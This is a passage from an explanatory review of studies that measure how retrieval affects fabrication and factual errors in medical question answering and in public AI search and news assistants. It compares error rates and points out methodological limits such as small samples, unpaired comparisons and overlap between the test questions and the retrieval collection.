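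None of the eight systems ran without retrieval, so the study can't show how much retrieval reduced fabrication. It also relied on the benchmark's existing labels for individual claims, and the researchers list expert review of such labels as future work. The study's best rates look better than those of the 2024 products, but it is easier to search for an answer about the text of one law than for an answer about conflicting court decisions.

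## Medical question answering

Medical societies publish guidelines that experts have checked, so retrieval in medicine can draw on better sources than in most fields. In small tests where such a source covered the questions, retrieval removed most or all of the fabrications that reviewers found. In a larger test that searched a broad mix of medical texts, retrieval made answers slightly less accurate. The difference depends partly on how much the model already knew and partly on how closely the documents matched the questions. The match was close in several studies because the researchers wrote their questions from the documents that the model then searched.

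### Contrast media and cancer information

Radiologists often inject iodine-based contrast media to make blood vessels and organs show up on CT scans, and a wrong dose or an overlooked risk can harm the patient. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested Llama 3.2 11B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on 100 invented consultations. A radiologist checked each answer for errors that could change a patient's care, without knowing which system had written it. Eight of Llama's answers contained such errors without retrieval, and none did with it. For a child weighing 15 kilograms, for example, Llama gave a total dose of 5 to 10 mL without retrieval and 22.5 to 30 mL with it.

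Finding no errors in 100 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The conditions were also close to ideal. Llama searched only 66 short passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had drafted them from guidelines and hospital protocols, and two radiologists had revised them. Radiologists had checked the consultations against the same guidelines.

Three larger models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, made no such errors even without retrieval, and on average the radiologist ranked all three above the retrieval-augmented Llama. The small model's advantage is that patient data can stay inside the hospital.

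Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared a curated source with the open web. They built six chatbots by setting up both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three ways, with the cancer information site of Japan's National Cancer Center, with Google results, and with no outside source. The chatbots answered 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer site covered 31 of them, and the rest came from topics on Yahoo! Answers that the site did not cover. One author graded the answers and referred unclear cases to a physician. The researchers counted invented names, incorrect information and potentially harmful claims without evidence as hallucinations.

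| Chatbot | Questions answered | Hallucinated, all 62 questions | Hallucinated, 31 covered questions | Hallucinated, 31 other questions | Hallucinated, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 62 | 37% | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 62 | 40% | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-4 with Google | 30 | 13% | 6% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 with Google | 50 | 23% | 10% | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-4 with cancer site | 22 | 0% | 0% | No answers | 0% |
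| GPT-3.5 with cancer site | 30 | 3% | 6% | No answers | 7% |

The rates of 0% and 6% in the paper's abstract, for the chatbots that used the cancer site, apply only to questions the site covered. Abstention accounts for part of the improvement. GPT-4 with the cancer site correctly declined all 31 questions the site didn't cover, but it also declined 9 that the site did cover. Abstention probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. At the rate GPT-4 hallucinated without the site, about eight of its 22 answers would have been faulty, but the reviewers found none.

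Google results helped much less on questions the cancer site didn't cover. When GPT-4 answered those with Google, it hallucinated in 6 of 16 answers, about the same rate as without search. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 11 of 22, a higher rate than without search. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, GPT-4 named turkey tail both with and without Google, and GPT-3.5 named it with Google, although no good evidence supports the claim. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that some of the pages Google returned contained misinformation, but they did not check them.

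### Tests that found no benefit

Some heart patients need antibiotics before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening infection. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) wrote 28 true-or-false questions about the American Heart Association's 2021 guidance on this use of antibiotics. They let models search the guidance and compared three models' scores with those from their own earlier study without retrieval. GPT-4o answered 78.6% correctly both times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with retrieval, at 62.9% and 69.3% respectively.

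None of these differences was statistically significant. With 28 questions, each one is worth 3.6 percentage points, and a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers ran each model five times, which reduces the effect of random variation in its answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. When they began each prompt by telling the model it was an experienced dentist, retrieval slightly raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini but still lowered Claude's.

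The grading counted refusals and expressions of uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it may often have given no definite answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether retrieval led any model to fabricate more.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, ran a larger and more detailed test. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages, and 18 medical experts graded the answers. With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

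Chance could explain these drops. The margin of error on the difference between GPT-4o's two sets of answers would be about nine points if the sets were independent, and it is probably only somewhat smaller because they are paired. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were true. But an improvement as large as those in the contrast media and cancer studies would have been easy to detect.

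The search performed poorly. It drew on research papers, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, but only 22% of the passages supported anything that a correct answer had to include, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer. Llama also added references of its own, which made up 38% of its total, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these. Even with retrieval, more than a quarter of all Llama's references may have been invented.

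### Why the results differ

As with short factual questions, retrieval has less to correct when a model already answers correctly without it. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the heart guideline in training because it is so well known. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they improved their system by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new query. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the improved system raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the three where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

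Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Wada and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both tested small Llama models and got different results. The documents differed more. Radiologists had prepared Wada and colleagues' 66 passages on contrast media specifically for the task being tested, while Kim and colleagues used a larger, general collection. In Kim and colleagues' data, when a retrieved passage supported an essential point and Llama cited it, Llama's coverage of the point rose from 50.5% without retrieval to 56.9% with it. When no passage supported the point, coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

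A good document can also be hard to search. The heart guideline lists its antibiotic regimens mostly in tables, and Rewthamrongsris and colleagues used software that split the text into pieces of about 1,000 characters. They think this may have hurt retrieval, but they didn't report how often the search found the right piece.

Different grading rules widened the gap between the studies. If a model declined to answer because the text lacked the answer, the cancer study would count that as avoiding a hallucination, but the endocarditis study would count it as an error. Wada and colleagues counted only mistakes that could change a patient's care, whereas Kim and colleagues failed an answer for any false statement.

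### Approved sites and the open web

Restricting a web search to approved sites gives some of the benefits of a curated collection with little effort. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this on three systems from the search company Perplexity in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. Each system answered 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology, four times using the open web and four times using only the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced them.

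The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic system, Sonar; from 80% to 88% for Sonar-Pro; and from 81% to 89% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. It cut Sonar's rate of wrong answers, initially 11.7%, by about a third. For the two stronger systems, the rate of wrong answers hardly changed, so most of their gain came from answers that would otherwise have been partly inaccurate.

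Sonar was also less likely to get a good grade when it cited a blog, news site or other nonprofessional source. The sources may not have caused the errors, since Sonar may have found worse pages for harder questions. The effect was not significant for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, so a stronger model may be better at ignoring poor sources.

All three systems searched the web in both settings, so the study measures the effect of better sources, not of retrieval itself. An earlier study by the same group provides a rough baseline. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues report that a GPT-4 model in that study answered 60% of neurology questions correctly without retrieval and 87% with documents.

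The approved sites belong to the organization whose guidelines contain the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the gains. They argue that authoritative sources in general mattered more, because OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that searches medical literature, performed about as well. But OpenEvidence got 82% right, almost the same as the two stronger Perplexity systems on the open web, so its score only weakly supports that argument. A better test, which the researchers propose, would be to ask the same questions but restrict the search to European neurology guidelines.

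### When the documents match the test

In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of medical texts to search while it took a multiple-choice exam for Swedish doctors, and its accuracy rose from 52.15% to 65.57%. But they had written the benchmark and knew what kinds of questions it contained, so they could choose texts to suit them. They warn that the result shows only that added text can help with specific questions, not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for patients.

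The two scores also seem to cover different questions. The score with retrieval comes from 488 questions, but the baseline of 52.15% matches 279 correct answers out of the full 535 and no whole number out of 488. Depending on how Gemini did on the 47 missing questions, the true gain could be from 8 to 18 points. Another reason the baseline was low is that the benchmark fails any answer in the wrong format. Several other models scored above 80% without documents.

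A matched collection inflates the estimate because the search succeeds more often in the test than it would in practice. Suppose a model without retrieval gets 30% of questions wrong. With retrieval, it gets 5% wrong when the documents contain the answer and 35% wrong when they don't. If the documents cover 95% of the test questions, the measured error rate is 6.5%, a reduction of more than three-quarters. If the same model and search program are used with documents that cover only half of what doctors and patients ask, the error rate is 20%, a reduction of one-third.

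In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from the pages of a heart failure website, then tested how well their system could find the answers on the same website. The best search method found an average of 93% of the relevant documents within its top seven results. This result is useful for choosing a search method, but it doesn't show how often the website could answer a patient's own question.

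Exam studies often have a milder version of the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reports that a system called Med-RISE raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9% to 80.8% on 800 questions and lowered its hallucination rate by 12.8 points. Some of the questions came from the US licensing exam, and the system's collection included 15 textbooks that students use to prepare for it. Med-RISE also checks facts before it answers, so retrieval may not account for all of the improvement. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, GPT-4o's accuracy on a Japanese exam for medical physicists rose from 77.0% to 84.6% when it could search 32 radiotherapy textbooks and guidelines. Students also prepare from such books, so using them is reasonable for an exam, but clinics get many questions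 that textbooks don't answer.

Scores are inflated most directly when the collection contains near copies of the test questions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, measured this in a task where models infer from a description of a seizure which part of the brain it started in. The models could retrieve similar cases with the correct region attached. As a check, the researchers wrote a simple program that used no language model and relied on the most similar case. It scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score dropped to 50.4 when they kept identical descriptions from appearing in both the collection and the test, and to 49.0 when they also separated cases from the same publication, so overlap had accounted for almost seven points.

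### Newer models

The best paired test on newer models is *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* by Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026). Five models answered 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer made up details or contradicted either the reference answer or established knowledge.

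| Model | Answers with a hallucination, without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |

Retrieval helped the strong models as well as the weak ones by this measure. The strong models' overall accuracy, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, improved much less. GPT-5 gained 0.30 points and DeepSeek 0.36, and neither gain was statistically significant. An answer can be mostly right and still contain an invented detail, so retrieval can reduce hallucinations without raising the accuracy score much.

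Retrieval also shortened the answers, from an average of 484 words to 264, which left less room for mistakes. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the shorter length alone would have cut the average hallucination rate from 42% to about 26%. The measured rate with retrieval was 4%, so most of the drop must have another cause. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, the judge found no hallucinations, as we would expect if missing knowledge causes them.

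However, the guideline supplied both the passages and the reference answers. About a third of the questions were about the strength of its recommendations or the quality of the evidence, which a model can hardly work out from general medical knowledge. The researchers repeated the test with 25 new questions, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%, but the new questions came from the same guideline.

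The absolute rates are uncertain too. Three surgeons also graded the answers with the citations removed, but 98.5% of the time they could still tell whether an answer had used retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied mainly on search logs and the automated judge, which was given the same text. In an earlier round, the surgeons had found hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without retrieval, compared with the judge's 36%. In the later round, the surgeons and the judge flagged similar shares of answers overall, so the surgeons had evidently become stricter.

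*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model on 213 real prescriptions, first on its own and then with information from the drugs' package inserts. The share of reviews with a hallucination fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. Retrieval removed hallucinations from 33 reviews and introduced them in only one, while 9 had hallucinations in both conditions. In eight of the ten reviews with hallucinations after retrieval, the errors involved drug interactions, mostly where a patient was taking more than two drugs and the model had to combine several inserts.

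Here too, the retrieval source overlaps with the standard used to judge the answers. In 16 of the 42 cases without retrieval, the error was a drug interaction that the package insert did not mention. An interaction can be real even if the insert omits it, so the test partly measures faithfulness to the inserts.

Giving a model the relevant facts may matter more than how it gets them. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, retrieval lowered a model's mean hallucination score from 2.3 to 1.4, while training it further on medical material instead lowered the score to 1.3. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

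GPT-5 dates from 2025, so even these results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which probably know more medicine.

### Why there is no pooled estimate

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, of which 18 examined retrieval. They rated 11 of the 44 as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Common weaknesses included small test sets and a lack of clinical validation. In a narrative summary, they report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, but they did not calculate a pooled effect because the studies' designs and measures differed too much. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also does not pool results, for similar reasons, including the different definitions of hallucination. Only 5 of its 21 sources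 were empirical studies.

Vollmer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that pooled results for performance in general and found an effect of 1.35 in favor of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Vollmer's paper doesn't specify what the number measures, and Rewthamrongsris and colleagues describe it as an improvement by a factor of 1.35. A model that is right 70% of the time would reach almost 95% if its accuracy were multiplied by 1.35, but only 76% if the figure is an odds ratio, which is common in medical meta-analyses.

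## Public search assistants and news

Public search products come close to benchmark accuracy on benchmark questions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered 91% of SimpleQA questions correctly in early 2026. Error rates are higher on questions about the news and on the prompts people send to ChatGPT. Almost none of these tests ran the same product without search, so they measure how often products make mistakes but not how much retrieval helps.

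### AI Overviews on SimpleQA

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, describes two rounds of 4,326 searches using SimpleQA's questions. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

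Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported everything in each overview. The share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. A correct overview could fail this check because of a single unsupported detail. When the two measures are combined, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

Some of the wrong answers linked to the right page. One overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another that found a suitable tourism site but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The sources were at fault in a third case, where the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead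 of 1986, and the Wikipedia page it cited gave both years.

Support fell even though accuracy rose. Oumi suggests that models that reason before answering may hallucinate more. Another possibility is that Gemini 3 answers more from memory. On Google's own FACTS tests, Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was worse at keeping to a supplied document. Oumi's data can't confirm either explanation.

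The 56% may also be too high. Oumi compared each overview with the page titles, the web addresses and the passages that Google's links highlighted, but not with the rest of each page. A claim could be counted as unsupported even if the page supported it elsewhere. Oumi checked its automated judge by hand on 25 correct overviews and found few mistakes, but this check doesn't address evidence in the rest of the page.

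### Google's objections and the 28% figure

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google also objected to using AI to grade AI, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

The faulty questions have a limited effect on Oumi's results. If they make up 3% of SimpleQA, as its creators estimated, they could explain about a third of the 9% of overviews that Oumi marked wrong. They can't easily explain the improvement from October to February, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version.

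Google has a stronger argument that the questions are unrepresentative. SimpleQA favors hard questions whose answers are on the web, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be higher or lower than 9%.

This also undermines the most striking claim in the Times article, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers. But many searches produce no overview. In a sample of trending searches from spring 2026, only 13.7% did, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million an hour, before allowing for the unusual questions.

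The Times compared Oumi's results with Google's finding that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. TechSpot explains that this figure is for Gemini 3 without Google Search. Taken at face value, a drop from 28% to 9% would mean search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

That is the right kind of comparison, but it isn't paired. The Times article doesn't identify the test behind the 28%, so the questions may differ, and the figure may include questions the model declined. The models probably differ too. The Decoder thinks Google Search was using a less capable Flash version of Gemini 3, which would presumably make more errors from memory and so gain more from search. Oumi could assess only searches where Google displayed an overview with links Oumi could read. The two figures suggest that search helps a good deal on questions of this kind, but they aren't enough to establish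 how much.

### One claim in nine

News reports have also said that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support from the cited sources, a figure from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

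| Result | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Not in the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page says 2023) |

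This test measures faithfulness, so the 11% of claims that failed are not necessarily false. AXS, for example, may well have sold Coachella tickets. Google responds in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches run in the background. That could explain where an unsupported claim came from, but a reader who follows the links still can't verify it.

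The judge seems reliable. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98, and the other two were too lenient. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which account for 14% of the links. If those sites supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would be 5.3% instead of 11%. Live information also inflates the rate. An overview might report the current temperature correctly, but the weather page would show a different one by the time the researchers saved it.

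Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of overviews, close to the 56% that Oumi found among correct overviews. A typical overview makes 12 claims, so the 58% figure is consistent with Xu and colleagues' rate of one unsupported claim in nine. Oumi's rate per claim was three times as high, at 33%. Its narrower reading of the cited pages probably explains part of the difference, and its harder questions may explain some of the rest.

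Unsupported claims were less common on health (5%) and politics (6%) than overall. Google also shows overviews less often for politics, on only 7.5% of the trending searches in that category. Leaving out the overview is a form of abstention that can prevent errors a chatbot might make because it has to give some reply.

Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims. Source quality can still affect factual accuracy, as it did in the neurology tests of approved sites.

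### Finding the source of an excerpt

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes the results. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They graded each answer on whether it identified the right article, publisher and address, with separate labels for incomplete, partly wrong and completely wrong answers.

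The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

The 60% error rate is for identifying the source of an excerpt, which is a much narrower task than answering ordinary questions. If someone asks how many people a flood killed, dozens of reports may contain the number, and any of them will do. But an excerpt comes from one article, so a tool that finds another newspaper's report of the same flood fails the test even though it has the facts. A tool that finds the right text also fails if it links to a copy on Yahoo News.

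The task also suits a conventional search engine, which can match the exact words. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original within the first three results. A chatbot that turns the excerpt into a short query about its subject may lose the wording that identifies the original. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and in those cases the best response was to decline.

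The test is a good measure of how often the tools get references wrong and how often they guess. All of the tools except Copilot were more likely to give a wrong answer than to state that they couldn't find the article. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the cheaper versions but also made more errors, because they declined less often. As Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges, the design may not reflect how people use these tools, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tools have also changed a lot since early 2025.

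### News answers graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a test closer to ordinary use. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

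| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | The source is missing, impossible to verify or doesn't support the claim |
| Accuracy | 20% | Facts are wrong or quotations are inaccurate |
| Context | 14% | A non-expert would get an incomplete or misleading picture |
| Any of the five criteria | 45% | Includes the above, opinion presented as fact, and added editorial comment |

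The 45% figure, often the headline, is not a fabrication rate, because an answer that is entirely true can still fail for lacking sources or background. The accuracy figure is the closest to a fabrication rate, but it covers outdated information as well as invented details, according to the EBU (2025) press release.

Gemini also considerably raised the overall share of answers with any significant problem, which would have been about 34% without it. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the broadcaster's comedy segments without explaining that it was satire, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

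Even within this study, answers to questions that resembled SimpleQA's had fewer significant problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, as did 14% of answers about where Musk is from. The figure was 47% for answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing.

The BBC had run an earlier round with its own questions. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants declined 3% of questions in the first round and 0.5% in the second, so they did not improve by avoiding difficult questions. The two rounds used different versions of the assistants, and search was available in both, so the change can't be attributed to retrieval.

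### News tests in 2026

The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news by then, up from 7% a year earlier. Other organizations have run newer tests with different questions.

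In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested 11 chatbots on ten false news stories. Overall, they repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. For example, Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and all six chatbots challenged the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

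NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to search engines, since a reader who sees one good link among several bad ones may still choose a bad one. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's corrected most of the false stories. For recent events, this comparison is more useful than a closed-book test, because a model without search couldn't know about a story that appeared after its training.

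NPR graded the main point of each answer, while the company Forum AI failed an answer for any false claim. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one false claim in 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Many of the false claims were precise details that a reader would be unlikely to question, such as a stock price off by a few dollars. Claude had the best average score for the quality of its sources, which again suggests that finding good pages is not enough to prevent false claims.

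Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers the same test, which had more than 3,100 questions. It reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so factual errors can't account for most of the failures.

### Full Fact's tests before and after a correction

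In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, reported on a test it had begun in February. Its reporters asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about doubtful claims just before publishing an article on each, and again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, but did not report how many questions they had asked, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

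The second round of questions partly isolates the effect of adding one article to the web. After Full Fact published an article about a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window, all the models that had called the picture real corrected their answers. Of the 39 errors across all claims, 33 came before Full Fact published its article on the claim and six came after. Five of those six repeated an earlier mistake. In the other, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, so Full Fact's articles don't necessarily account for all of the improvement.

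Most of the first 33 errors concerned pictures or videos. A text search can't do much with a new fake image until someone has written about it. OpenAI objected that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images, and had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. These are reasonable objections to treating the errors as typical of consumer products, but weaker objections to the comparison of answers before and after publication.

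Full Fact has since started asking chatbots the same questions every day. It put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods. But some answers changed from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

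Gemini made one of its errors when reasoning from correct figures. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. Its answer, 12,210, therefore wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Better search might have found the official half-year total.

### Better models or better search?

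The best evidence on everyday use comes from OpenAI, which can sample the prompts people send to ChatGPT. In 2025, it published error rates on such prompts for four models, all with browsing available.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
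| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These rates are well above those on OpenAI's long-answer benchmarks. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's rate is more than four times its highest rate on LongFact and FActScore, and o3's is more than double its own highest. Real users ask about much more than famous people and broad concepts, and there may be no good page to retrieve for some of their questions.

The drop from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking is large, and the newer model achieved it while still making 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3. But both models could browse, so the difference measures the effect of a better model, including any improvement in searching and reading, and not the effect of retrieval.

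OpenAI published no results for the same prompts with browsing off, so the 4.5% error rate doesn't show how much search helped. Search would have removed a tenth of the errors if gpt-5-thinking had made errors in 5% of its claims without browsing, and 70% of them if it had made errors in 15%. Oumi's rise from 85% to 91% doesn't isolate the effect of search either, because it followed a change of model in a product that used search all along.

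The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that did include a closed-book condition. Relying on memory, models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every type of verdict counts equally. Built-in web search did not make them reliable fact-checkers. They did better when the researchers gave them carefully selected evidence, so at least some of their errors with web search came from what the search had found.
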